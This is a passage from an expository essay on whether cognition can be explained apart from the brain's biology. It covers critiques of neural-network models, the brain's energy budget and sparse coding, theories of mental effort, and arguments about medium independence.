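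In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue for the second possibility. They point out that a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical one without sharing its mechanism. Photographs make it easy to mistake accurate prediction for a shared mechanism, because an object's features tend to occur together. If every face in a set of pictures is round and pink, a unit that detects pink will predict the response of a neuron that detects roundness, and only a picture with one feature but not the other will reveal the difference.

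Bowers and colleagues argue that neural networks account for almost no findings from the psychology of vision. They want modellers to rely on controlled experiments, such as comparing how well people recognize photographs and line drawings of the same objects. Brain-Score, a popular benchmark for these networks, uses data from an experiment that made this comparison, but averages the results with those for other kinds of image.

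The clock example is less damaging to Cao and Yamins than it may seem, because they compare a network's inner layers with stages in the brain as well as comparing outputs. But the problem of correlated features applies to inner layers too. Defenders of the networks reply that the critics have produced no better model, and *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) reports that models built from easily understood features, such as the Gabor model of the first visual area, have predicted neural activity less well. Chirimuuta agrees that the networks predict far better than earlier hand-built models, but thinks this improvement comes with a loss of understanding.

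### The evidence since then

Linsley and Serre (2023) report in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* that as vision networks have become larger and more accurate, their strategies have become less like people's. This suggests that better performance does not force networks towards the brain's solution.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) think neural networks can increasingly describe human thought at Marr's algorithmic level, partly because people don't follow logical rules perfectly either. But people learn language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions of words and word fragments. Models trained on human amounts of text are much less capable. Brains and language models may therefore reach similar abilities under very different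 constraints, which is a reason to doubt that they use the same algorithm.

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) tested how much of the apparent match between language models and brains remains under strict controls. The controls included random features that changed as smoothly over time as the model's own, and the model's real features shifted to the wrong times. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a simple baseline, but none beat both the baseline and the best control. Timing and smoothness could therefore produce much of the apparent match.

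Jia's result is a serious warning, but it comes from limited data and does not rule out better matches elsewhere. In one dataset, activity from one recording session passed part of the test when Jia used it as a model of another session. In a second dataset, even comparisons between people's brains failed, so we can conclude little from a language model's failure there. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) is cautiously optimistic about large models in brain science, but warns that without evidence of shared mechanisms we may replace one black box with another.

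*Local learning is all you need* (2026) presents networks based on predictive coding, the theory that higher stages of the brain predict activity in lower ones and learn from the errors. The networks' top-down predictions accounted for some brain activity that their bottom-up signals did not, and this contribution grew as learning became more local. The result supports Whittington and Dorrell's claim that local learning is a constraint. They also claim that the rules by which synapses change probably matter little. Both claims can be true if it matters that learning is local but not which local rule synapses follow.

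### The case for the details they set aside

Some algorithms depend on spike timing. A model of the barn owl's hearing that kept only each neuron's average firing rate would leave out the information the owl uses to locate a sound. In 1997, Mark Stopfer and colleagues reported that honeybees had trouble telling similar odours apart when a drug stopped the relevant neurons from firing in synchrony. Whittington and Dorrell accept that neurons sometimes compute with timing, but regard such cases as exceptions.

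Whittington and Dorrell's reasoning about efficiency implies that dendrites could affect the choice of algorithm. Their twisted XOR calculation assumes that a neuron fires if the sum of its inputs is above zero. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that dendrites of some human cortical neurons respond strongly to a moderate input and more weakly to a larger one. In principle, this lets a single cell compute XOR. A network of such cells might not need four neurons to recognize the four inputs, so the most efficient algorithm could change at a different value of Δ. Whether dendrites affect the algorithm depends partly on how efficient the alternatives are, and a calculation that uses only simple neurons can't settle it.

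Neuromodulators are also hard to classify. Recordings from dopamine neurons helped researchers discover that the brain learns from the difference between the reward it expects and the reward it gets. Perhaps another chemical could carry the same signal, in which case dopamine would only implement the algorithm. But Whittington and Dorrell also cite evidence that dopamine marks certain memories in synapses and so affects which ones the hippocampus replays. A model without this marking would need some other way to choose which memories to replay.

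The case for glia is more speculative. Worden (2025) proposes in *Multi-State Neurons* that chemical messengers inside a neuron switch some of its synapses off, so that the same wiring can form different circuits at different times. With ten messengers, each present or absent, a neuron could have up to 1,024 states. Glial cells called astrocytes might do something similar on a larger scale, since some touch as many as a million synapses.

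Worden estimates that messengers travel at up to 10 micrometres per second, so crossing a typical dendrite of 500 micrometres would take at least 50 seconds. This is too slow for recognizing a face, but the messengers could change how a circuit works during a longer task. Worden offers no new experimental evidence for the proposal, and argues partly that evolution is unlikely to have left so much chemical machinery unused. But the same machinery also grows and maintains the cell, so it would be useful even if it never affected an algorithm.

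## Energy use as a constraint on models of cognition

Several of the facts on Whittington and Dorrell's list concern the resources the brain uses, and neuroscientists have measured energy most closely of these. An adult's brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but accounts for about 20% of the energy the body uses at rest. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, estimate that it uses about 17 watts. Functional descriptions of memory or vision usually leave energy out, and whether they should depends on what energy use can explain.

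### Where the energy goes

Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, which brain cells make mainly from glucose. Signalling uses a lot of ATP because every signal lets charged ions flow through a neuron's membrane, and pumps then use ATP to push them back. In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated how much energy each step uses in the grey matter of a rat's brain, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. They assumed that neurons fire four times a second on average.

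Their largest item was the impulse itself, or spike, at 47%. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, explains that Attwell and Laughlin had extrapolated from the squid's giant nerve fibre, which is less efficient than a mammal's. In the squid, sodium is still flowing in when potassium starts to flow out, so the two currents partly cancel and the pumps have more to undo. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that the sodium entering during an impulse can be as little as 25% above the theoretical minimum. Later budgets, such as the one in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, therefore give a larger share to the currents that a signal sets off in the neurons receiving it:

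| Use of energy in grey matter | Attwell and Laughlin | *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* | Jamadar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currents in receiving neurons | 34% | about 50% | 49% |
| Impulses | 47% | 22% | 9% |
| Keeping up the resting voltage | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Recycling transmitter and moving calcium at synapses | 6% | the remainder | 12% |
| General upkeep of cells | left out | left out | 11% |

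White matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres, spends only 18% of its energy on signals. The rest goes on resting voltages and upkeep.

The share of the brain's energy that goes to computation depends on what one counts as computing. William Levy and Victoria Calvert, in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, separate the energy the cortex uses for computation from the energy it uses to send signals over long distances. They estimate 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, or 35 times as much. A functional description lists operations such as adding and comparing, so on this estimate it would leave out most of the energy use. Two algorithms with the same number of steps could use very different amounts of energy if one required distant areas to exchange more signals.

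### How many neurons can be active at once

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) used an energy budget of this kind to estimate how much firing the human cortex can sustain. One spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, because it travels along a great length of fibre and sets off currents in thousands of other cells. After subtracting the energy needed for upkeep from the cortex's supply, Lennie found that the remainder could sustain an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds.

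Neurons in monkeys doing a task can fire up to 100 times a second for short periods. Suppose a strong signal is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second. The cortex's energy supply allows an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, so only about 1 in 312 cortical neurons, fewer than 1%, can send a strong signal at the same time, even if all the others are silent. If every neuron in the cortex averaged 13 spikes a second, the cortex alone would need more energy than the whole body normally uses.

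These figures are rough. When Lennie chose values that all lower the energy needed per spike, the sustainable average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, which would allow about 1 neuron in 53 to fire strongly at once. The later evidence that impulses are energy-efficient also suggests a somewhat higher number. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for the cortex to have enough energy for half its neurons to fire strongly at once.

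### Why expensive activity favours sparse codes

A limit on total activity doesn't determine how a group of neurons should use its share. In 1996 Levy and Robert Baxter worked out which level of activity carries the most information per unit of energy. In their simplest model, a neuron is active with probability p during each short interval and is otherwise silent. It uses one unit of energy when silent and r units when active, so its average use is 1 − p + rp.

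The most information such a neuron can carry in one interval, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is greatest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5, since the neuron's state is then hardest to guess. It falls to zero if the neuron is always silent or always active. Levy and Baxter looked for the p that maximizes the number of bits per unit of energy:

H(p) / (1 − p + rp)

Setting the derivative to zero and simplifying leaves a short condition:

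p = (1 − p)^r

If activity costs no more than silence, r is 1 and the best p is 0.5. As activity becomes more expensive, the best p falls:

| Cost of activity relative to rest (r) | Best p | Bits per unit of energy at best p | Bits per unit of energy at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.0076 | 0.0020 |

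When r is 100, the best code transmits about 2.5 times as much information per unit of energy as a code in which half the neurons are active. To transmit 100 bits, a brain area could use 100 neurons with p at 0.5, which would use 5,050 units of energy. Or it could use about 470 neurons with p at 0.033, each carrying only about 0.21 bits, which would use about 2,040 units. Neuroscientists call the second kind of code sparse.

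Lennie's figures suggest that r is high in the human cortex. Ten spikes in 200 milliseconds use about 24 billion ATP molecules, while maintaining one neuron's resting voltage for that time uses about 0.17 billion. That makes r about 140 and the best p about 2.6%. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* also counts the resting voltage of glia as a fixed energy use, which would lower r to about 105. Including all the other upkeep in Lennie's figures would lower r to about 47 and raise the best p to about 6%. The code should be sparse under any of these assumptions.

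A functional description could specify exactly which 100 bits the area transmits without favouring either code. The energy used by neural activity distinguishes them. However, the model treats neurons as independent and free of noise, and it leaves out the resources needed to grow the extra 370 cells and the space they take up. If space or the number of cells mattered more than energy, the best p would be closer to 0.5. Horace Barlow had argued decades earlier, on different grounds, that the brain represents things with few active neurons. Finding a sparse code in a brain therefore doesn't show that energy is the reason for it.

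Lennie combined the two results. If the best code has about 3% of neurons active within an area, but the whole cortex has enough energy for only about 0.3% to be active at once, then only about a tenth of the cortex can reach the 3% level at the same time. The brain would have to direct its energy to the areas a task requires. Lennie suggested that this is one reason the brain has selective attention, which psychologists usually explain by a limited capacity to process information.

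### Mouse vision on a restricted diet

Reducing an animal's food supply can test whether energy affects how its brain represents things. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, fed male mice less for two to three weeks, until they weighed 85% of their normal weight. They then recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex while the mice watched films and moving stripes. They let the mice eat their fill shortly before each recording, to measure the effects of long-term shortage rather than hunger.

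The neurons of food-restricted mice fired as often as those of other mice, but the excitatory currents that drove them were 29% smaller and needed 29% less ATP. The cells compensated by having 22% higher membrane resistance, so a given current changed the voltage more, and a resting voltage 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold.

These changes kept the cells firing but made them less reliable. Random fluctuations in voltage became larger, and a smaller rise was enough to set off a spike, so a cell that preferred vertical stripes fired more often in response to stripes at other angles. A typical cell responded to a 32% broader range of angles. In a water maze, where mice had to swim towards one pattern of stripes and away from another, the food-restricted mice did as well as the others when the patterns differed by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5 degrees.

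The signal for saving energy seems to be a drop in leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. Food restriction lowered the mice's leptin, and when Padamsey and colleagues gave them leptin for ten days, the neurons' precision returned to normal even though the mice were still on a restricted diet.

The result may not apply to female mice. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, found no significant energy saving or loss of precision in females that had lost the same proportion of their weight as the males. The females' leptin had also fallen much less. Their ATP use fell by 12%, compared with 24% in the males, and the researchers could not rule out a small effect.

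The male mice's neurons kept their firing rate but used less energy to produce each spike, which Levy and Baxter's model would not have predicted. In the model, neurons can save energy only by changing how often they fire, and there is no noise, so it cannot represent a loss of precision. The mouse result is a good reason to think that energy affects neural codes, but also a reason to be careful about deriving codes from a formula that includes only one way to save energy.

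### Using metabolism to judge and invent models

Haueis and Colaço (2025), in *Metabolic considerations for cognitive modeling*, argue that modellers should consider facts about the brain's energy use much more often. They say modellers can use these facts to evaluate existing models, ruling out any that a brain could not power, and as a starting point for new ones.

*Considering metabolism in cognitive models* (2025), an article from Colaço's university, LMU Munich, reports that Haueis and Colaço reject models on which memory depends on stable chemical equilibrium. Living cells have to use energy constantly to stay out of equilibrium, and a brain that reached it would be dead. This argument holds only for the whole system that stores and uses a memory, because a single stable component, such as a strand of DNA, can hold information without a constant supply of energy.

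Among the fibres that carry spikes, thin ones use less energy for each bit they transmit but are slower than thick ones. A modeller could use this trade-off to generate hypotheses about which signals are urgent enough to justify a thick fibre. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* reports that artificial networks trained to save energy learn to predict their input and suppress what they predicted.

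Haueis and Colaço call evaluative considerations "explanatory constraints", a term that leaves open whether energy belongs in the explanation or only limits which explanations are possible. If a modeller rejects an algorithm because it would need ten times the brain's power, the explanation they settle on need not include energy.

An explanation of why the brain uses one code rather than another should include energy use. If only 3% of neurons in an area are active, Levy and Baxter's explanation is that an active neuron uses about 100 times as much energy as a resting one. The explanation depends on this ratio, r. Like Chirimuuta's explanation of normalization, it also requires that evolution, development or learning favoured efficient codes. Energy still enters the explanation in a fairly abstract form, because r is a ratio and the formula is the same whether neurons use ATP or some other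 resource.

The food-restricted mice fit the same pattern. Once we know how broadly their cells respond to different angles, knowing their diet may not help us predict which stripes a mouse will confuse, so in Woodward's terms the diet could be conditionally irrelevant. But we need the diet to explain why a food-restricted mouse confuses stripes that its well-fed brother can tell apart.

### The cost of a brain and the cost of a task

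The strongest evidence against using energy to explain particular acts of thinking is that hard thinking uses little more energy than rest. According to Jamadar and colleagues, doing a task raises the brain's glucose use by only about 5% above rest. For a brain that uses 17 watts, this is less than one extra watt, so an hour of mental arithmetic would use less than one extra kilocalorie. More than 50 years before Marcus Raichle wrote *The restless brain*, Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues had noticed that tasks hardly affect the brain's total energy use, though Raichle remarks that people rarely cite them.

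*Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, 2025) reviews measurements of energy use in single brain regions, whole brains and whole bodies. A task can raise energy use in one region by up to 50%, but other regions often use less at the same time. The few studies that measured the whole brain found anything from no significant change to an increase of about 10%. Since the brain accounts for a fifth of the body's energy use, a 5% rise in the brain raises the body's total by 1%, while slow walking raises it by about 100%.

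Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka also discuss the popular claim that chess players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. In the laboratory, professional players did not use significantly more energy during a match than while sitting at rest. Some players may well lose weight at tournaments, but Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka consider stress a more likely cause than thinking.

Tasks add little to the brain's energy use, partly because a resting brain is still busy. People who stop working on a crossword don't stop hearing, remembering or daydreaming, and most neurons keep firing at some rate whatever the person is doing. Some of this firing may be necessary for the cells' health, since it seems to prevent toxic by-products from building up. Jamadar and colleagues add that a much quieter brain would be slow to start on a new task.

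This is compatible with the claim that energy use shaped the brain. The energy a brain needs can explain its sparse codes and short connections. But resting the brain saves little energy, so the extra energy used to do a crossword explains very little about who does crosswords. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka think cognition takes little extra energy partly because evolution has already made the brain so efficient.

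Lennie's argument depends on the brain's total energy use staying roughly constant. If the brain could use more energy for a hard task, it would not need to ration activity among its areas. A roughly constant total is therefore compatible with strict limits on how many neurons can be active, and may result from them.

The distinction changes how one should explain some behaviour, such as curiosity. Researchers have often looked for a later benefit of curiosity, such as finding more food, because an animal that explores without reward seems to be wasting energy. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka reply that a mammal's brain would use about the same energy whether or not the animal explored, so there is little waste to explain. A predator can still kill an exploring animal, and moving about uses extra energy even when thinking doesn't.

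Some kinds of mental activity may use more energy than others. Energy use tends to be highest while someone is learning a new skill, and can return to its baseline after training. In fruit flies, forming long-term memories seems to use enough energy to affect survival. Padamsey and colleagues describe how starving flies shut down the pathways they need for this kind of memory. When experimenters switched the pathways back on, the flies remembered again but died sooner. An explanation of why a starving fly fails to remember an odour the next day would be badly incomplete if it left out energy.

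There is also evidence that animals limit how much energy their brains use even when food is plentiful. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, cite experiments in which researchers artificially increased the energy supply inside neurons in the memory circuits of flies and mice, and long-term memory improved. This suggests that these circuits could normally support better memory if they had more energy, although it doesn't show that energy limits other abilities such as reasoning.

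### Putting costs into the functional description

Levy and Baxter's model starts with neurons and their running costs. Psychologists can also include costs without describing neurons at all. In 2020 Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set out a general method for this, which they call resource-rational analysis. A researcher first describes the problem a person is solving, as Marr recommended, then lists the procedures a limited mind could use and what each would cost. The prediction is that people will use the procedure with the highest value of

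expected benefit − expected cost

Suppose someone has to choose between two answers and can check the evidence as many times as they like. Each check points to the right answer 70% of the time, and the person goes with the majority. A right answer earns one dollar. If checks were free, the best plan would be to go on checking for ever. If each check costs something, there is a point at which another one is no longer worthwhile:

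| Number of checks | Chance of being right | Net gain if a check costs 2 cents | Net gain if a check costs 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 68 cents | 65 cents |
| 3 | 78% | 72 cents | 63 cents |
| 5 | 84% | 74 cents | 59 cents |
| 7 | 87% | 73 cents | 52 cents |

If each check costs 2 cents, the best plan is to check five times, which still leaves a person wrong about one time in six, but at 5 cents the best plan is to check only once and the person is wrong three times in ten. An observer who ignored these costs would call a person following either plan careless.

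Lieder and Griffiths applied this reasoning to anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they started from. If people improve an estimate by a series of small adjustments, and each one takes time, it can be rational to stop before the bias is gone. The account also predicts that people will adjust further when mistakes have worse consequences and less when their time is more valuable.

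The functional description then includes the resources used, along with the goal and the steps. Pillow cites such work as a reason to doubt that anyone can study Marr's levels separately. The resource could be time, or the chance to do something else, instead of energy. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite Lieder and Griffiths among those who infer from the brain's large energy use that cognition must take a lot of energy. If that inference fails, as the 5% figure suggests, the calculation about checks still works with seconds in place of energy.

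It matters where the cost figure comes from, however, because a researcher who can choose any cost that makes the prediction fit can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the table, someone who checks once might face a cost of 5 cents, or might just be careless. Independent evidence about costs would help to tell these apart. It could come from biology or from reaction times, which are easier to measure for many tasks.

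### Whether mental effort reflects energy

People tend to avoid hard thinking, as if it used up a limited resource. A common test is the N-back task, in which they see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They rate the task as more effortful as N increases, and prefer easier versions when given a choice. Otto and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave up money or accepted physical pain to avoid the hardest versions.

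Some psychologists proposed that self-control depletes glucose and that a sugary drink restores it. According to Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, later researchers could not replicate the benefit of glucose, and the falls in glucose after mental work were much smaller than the amounts supposed to restore performance.

Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, suggest a subtler energy theory, in which the brain plans its energy use over longer periods and limits activity before supplies run low. This avoids the problem with glucose, because the brain could conserve energy without being close to running out. But the theory still has to explain why the brain would make a task so unpleasant in order to save less than a kilocalorie an hour.

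Otto and colleagues compare three other accounts. One attributes effort to a limit on doing several tasks at once. Using the same representations for many tasks helps people learn and generalize, but tasks that share representations interfere with each other, so the brain has to concentrate on one at a time. Effort then reflects the value of what a person misses by not doing something else. This could also explain, without Lennie's appeal to energy, why attention is selective.

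Daydreaming is presumably worth the same whether someone is doing a 2-back or a 3-back task, yet the 3-back feels harder, which is a problem for explaining mental effort by lost opportunities. Defenders of that explanation can answer that the harder task leaves less capacity free for daydreaming. Otto and colleagues accept that this might work, but worry that the idea of a lost opportunity is loose enough to fit almost any result.

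Another account measures effort by how far a person has to revise their expectations. Choosing one of two equally likely responses takes 1 bit of information, while choosing one of eight takes 3, which explains why people are slower when they have more options. The N-back task always has the same two answers, though, so the measure also has to include changes in what people hold in memory. People who could choose between memory tasks preferred frequent updating to holding the same items for longer, which is some evidence against revision being the main source of effort.

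The remaining account comes from network control theory, a branch of engineering mathematics. It treats a pattern of activity across the brain as a state, and uses the brain's wiring to calculate how strong an input is needed to move from one state to another. On this view, tasks feel effortful when they require states that are hard to reach or maintain. Engineers call the required input "energy", but it is a quantity in the model and does not directly measure ATP. To link it to metabolism, researchers would have to show that states requiring more of this input also use more glucose.

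Otto and colleagues point out that the last two accounts can both be traced to metabolism, since revising an expectation or changing a pattern of activity takes physical work. They also describe a problem for any simple link between energy and effort. People absorbed in a demanding game or piece of music often report little effort, although they seem to be exercising a lot of control. Perhaps a task feels effortful when someone seems to be making little progress for the resources they are using.

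Biological factors other than energy may also limit cognition. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka mention a study in which prolonged mental work led to a build-up of glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, in the prefrontal cortex but not in the visual cortex. Too much glutamate is toxic to neurons, so fatigue might reflect the difficulty of keeping it at a safe level. If this is right, an explanation of why people give up on hard problems late in the day might need to include some brain chemistry but not energy use.

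## Whether cognitive functions could run in other materials

A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can both multiply 7 by 8, though they use very different amounts of energy and share almost no physical parts. Many philosophers expect that very different physical systems could likewise remember, perceive and decide. If these functions are computations, neurons are just one way of carrying them out. Critics answer that cognition depends too much on the brain's energy supply and chemistry for this to be true, or at least for it to be of practical interest.

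### What medium independence means

John Haugeland introduced the term "medium independence" in 1985 to describe formal systems, which consist of tokens and rules for manipulating them. For example, people play chess with wooden pieces, by post and on screens, and a bishop move is the same move in all three. The material has to provide enough distinguishable states for the pieces and squares, and its other properties matter only for convenience.

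Gualtiero Piccinini describes what a physical computer works on as medium-independent. A digital computer follows rules for strings of digits, which can be made of any material that lets the machine tell the digits apart. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) quotes his contrast with digestion, which consists of particular chemical changes to particular substances, so a machine that manipulated symbols for starch and sugar would not be digesting anything.

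In *Two senses of medium independence*, Williams distinguishes Haugeland's use of the term from Piccinini's. For Haugeland, the medium-independent thing is an abstract object, like a number, while for Piccinini it is a physical thing described without most of its details.

Multiple realizability, which was all that Fodor's argument needed, is a weaker property than medium independence. Corkscrews are multiply realizable because a waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew do the same job in different ways, but they are not medium-independent, because both have to be rigid enough to pull a real cork. Morse code is medium-independent, and therefore also multiply realizable, because it needs only a difference between short and long, which flashes, sounds or marks on paper can all supply. Miłkowski argues in *Computation and Multiple Realizability* that people who think the mind computes should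 rely on medium independence, because whether something counts as multiply realized depends too much on one's interests.

Piccinini thinks neural signals are medium-independent. The rate and timing of spikes work in much the same way whether they carry information about light, sound or touch, and a silicon circuit could produce the same rates and timings. But *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* objects that nobody has shown that the brain computes only with spikes. If some neurotransmitters also play this role, then either some cognitive operations are not computations, the brain does not compute in the sense of existing mathematical theories, or some computations depend on their medium.

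### Thagard's argument from energy

Thagard (2021), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, uses energy to attack substrate independence, which is another name for medium independence. The argument runs:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material of the system.
3. So information processing depends on the material.
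4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard concedes that this argument is not strictly deductive, because A may depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. For example, whether a calculator works depends on its power supply, and the power supply depends on whether the battery is alkaline or lithium, but 7 times 8 comes to 56 with either battery. Thagard later explains that A depends on B if changes in B cause important changes in A. Changing the type of battery may have an important effect on how long the calculator runs, but it doesn't change the answers.

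The best defence of the argument is that speed is often part of the function. An animal that takes a minute to recognize a predator is unlikely to survive. Thagard's example of a hopeless material is toilet paper, since a network made of it would run too slowly, break too easily and need too much energy. His point is convincing for toilet paper but less so for silicon, since transistors switch much faster than neurons fire.

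The second premise also omits that energy use depends on how a system is organized as well as on its material. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, or about 25 million times the brain's power. But IBM's TrueNorth, a silicon chip with a brain-like layout, runs a million simple artificial neurons on 70 milliwatts. Matching the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take 86,000 such chips and about 6 kilowatts. The comparison is crude, because the chip's neurons have far fewer connections than real ones. Still, most of the saving comes from rearranging silicon rather than switching to living material.

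Thagard ultimately concludes that substrate independence fails in some important real cases, and that only further research can show whether human thought will transfer to computers. This is a more modest position than the numbered argument suggests.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing the cells of someone's brain, one by one, with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. He thought the person would, in all likelihood, keep speaking exactly as before. If the process could continue until no neurons were left, the same mental organization would be running in silicon. David Chalmers later used a version of this story to argue about conscious experience. For cognition, the story's crucial assumption is that a chip could have the same inputs and outputs as a neuron.

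Thagard doubts on practical grounds that chips could replace brain cells. He argues that chips are too large to fit among the cells, operate on a different timescale, and need a different power supply. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik mechanical heart in 1982, and decades later doctors still used such hearts only as temporary replacements. These are good reasons to think that nobody will replace a brain soon, but a smaller chip that used less power might avoid these problems.

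Engineers have made some progress in reproducing the electrical behavior of neurons. The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* describes a silicon chip a quarter the size of a postage stamp. The mathematical model behind it predicted with 94 to 97% accuracy how neurons from a rat's brainstem would respond to electrical input.

The chemical part looks much harder. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, asks whether something other than neurons could have the brain's functional organization, leaving consciousness aside. Neurons respond to many substances besides the transmitters that reach them at synapses. Nitric oxide diffuses between neurons, glia and blood vessels, and affects how synapses change. Cells use ATP for energy and also release it as a signal to their neighbours.

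A chip surrounded by living cells would therefore need sensors for all these substances and a way to make and release them. It would also have to change with use, since Cao counts a cell's changes to its own state among its outputs. Proteins recognize many of these molecules by their shape, so the most practical sensor for a molecule may be the protein that neurons already use. A chip that could do everything a neuron does might contain much of a neuron's chemistry.

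Replacing every cell at once would avoid part of this problem, because the replacements would not have to interact with living neighbours. A computer could store the concentration of nitric oxide as a number, just as Spaun stores voltages. Cao answers that simulating chemistry takes an enormous amount of computation, even for a single interaction between two proteins that lasts less than a millisecond. But this is a problem only if the function depends on molecular movements in that much detail. A model of the worm could represent a neuropeptide's effect on a distant cell as an extra connection with a delay, without simulating the shape of any molecule. Researchers would have to test whether this shortcut loses anything important.

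Cao's doubts concern the whole set of states and processes that make up ordinary mental life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter to them. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019) reports a similar view, that different models of the brain will reproduce different behaviour to within a given margin of error, and that no single model is privileged.

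Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, objects to the idea of a perfect functional duplicate. A chip that replaced a neuron might respond a millisecond late, and as chips replaced more neurons, such differences would accumulate and slightly change the person's behaviour. Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to do something the neuron might have done anyway. If a neuron responds to a tap on the skin with four to six spikes, a chip that always produces five is close enough.

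Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change in response to their own activity. Suppose an hour of tapping shifts the neuron's range to between seven and nine spikes. The chip's five spikes are now wrong, and the error may affect how neighbouring cells change. An engineer could make the chip shift too, but would first have to learn the rule that governs the neuron's changes. This makes an exact duplicate very unlikely, but leaves open how close a copy needs to be. A millisecond's delay would hardly matter for remembering a phone number, but locating a sound depends on differences of microseconds in when it reaches each ear.

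### Practical medium independence

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, wants to move the debate from what is possible in principle to what is feasible. On this account, what a system can do is practically medium-independent if

- there is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material, and
- the description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities that researchers have found in the system.

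"Fundamentally different" means as different as inorganic chemistry is from the chemistry of living cells. "Feasibly" means with resources that people could reasonably expect to have. Chirimuuta counts only the brain's cognitive capacities, since nobody expects a computer to maintain cell membranes.

Most familiar computers could be made of different materials without changing what they can do. For example, a rigid plastic disc could replace the metal one in an old analogue calculating device. Quantum computers are probably an exception, because ordinary machines could not match their speed.

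For brains, meeting one of the two conditions makes the other harder to meet. People can build artificial neural networks out of silicon, but these networks leave out the chemistry involved in learning and learn at very different rates from animals. A description that included every molecular signal might account for everything the brain does, but it would take too many resources to run. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists have not settled whether a description with an intermediate level of detail would meet both conditions, and notes that Arkhipov and colleagues' highly simplified cortical model performed surprisingly well.

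The word "all" makes the second condition very demanding. If one cognitive ability depended on chemistry that was impractical to copy, the brain as a whole would fail the condition, even if its memory for digits could easily be transferred to silicon. Someone could therefore accept Chirimuuta's conclusion about the brain and still share Cao's optimism about particular abilities.

### Whether evolution could afford waste

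Chirimuuta also gives a general reason to expect brains to fail the test, and introduces it by comparing two ways of signalling with an arm. In a digital code, the arm is either up or down, which gives one bit of information. In an analogue code, the arm's angle also carries information. If an observer can reliably distinguish 16 angles, one arm carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the digital code would need four arms to carry the same amount.

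The analogue code needs fewer arms because it uses more of the positions each arm can take, but it is sensitive to noise. If the arm can move through 180 degrees, each of the 16 positions covers about 11 degrees. Sending 8 bits with one arm would take 256 positions of about 0.7 degrees each, and most people couldn't hold an arm that steady. The digital code would need eight arms, but each could wobble a good deal. Computer engineers need this reliability, so they have accepted that digital machines use more resources.

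Chirimuuta argues that a system needs less energy and material if it exploits more of its material's properties, without claiming that the brain is an analogue computer. Energy and materials were scarce throughout the evolution of nervous systems. A system that people could copy in a very different material would have to rely on properties that both materials share, leaving many of its own unused. Chirimuuta concludes that scarcity ruled out such a wasteful design, so brains must depend heavily on the special properties of living cells.

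Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, uses the example of a flock of sheep whose positions on a hillside carry messages. If electric fences kept the sheep on fixed paths, any other object that could stand on the paths could replace a sheep. Alternatively, one could let the sheep wander and gradually develop a code that fits their habits. This needs no fences, but replacing the sheep with goats would garble the messages because goats wander differently.

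This is a good reason to expect cognition to depend somewhat on its material, but it isn't enough to establish the argument's conclusion. Brains do use resources to keep irrelevant physical changes from disturbing their functions. A spike is nearly all-or-nothing, so its timing can survive a long journey. Chirimuuta accepts that spikes take more resources than local chemical signals, and that brains use them where signals have to travel far and arrive at precise times. The crabs' circuits also kept the relative timing of their cells nearly constant over a wide range of temperatures. Whatever keeps it constant protects the circuits' function from changes in temperature, as a fan does in a computer.

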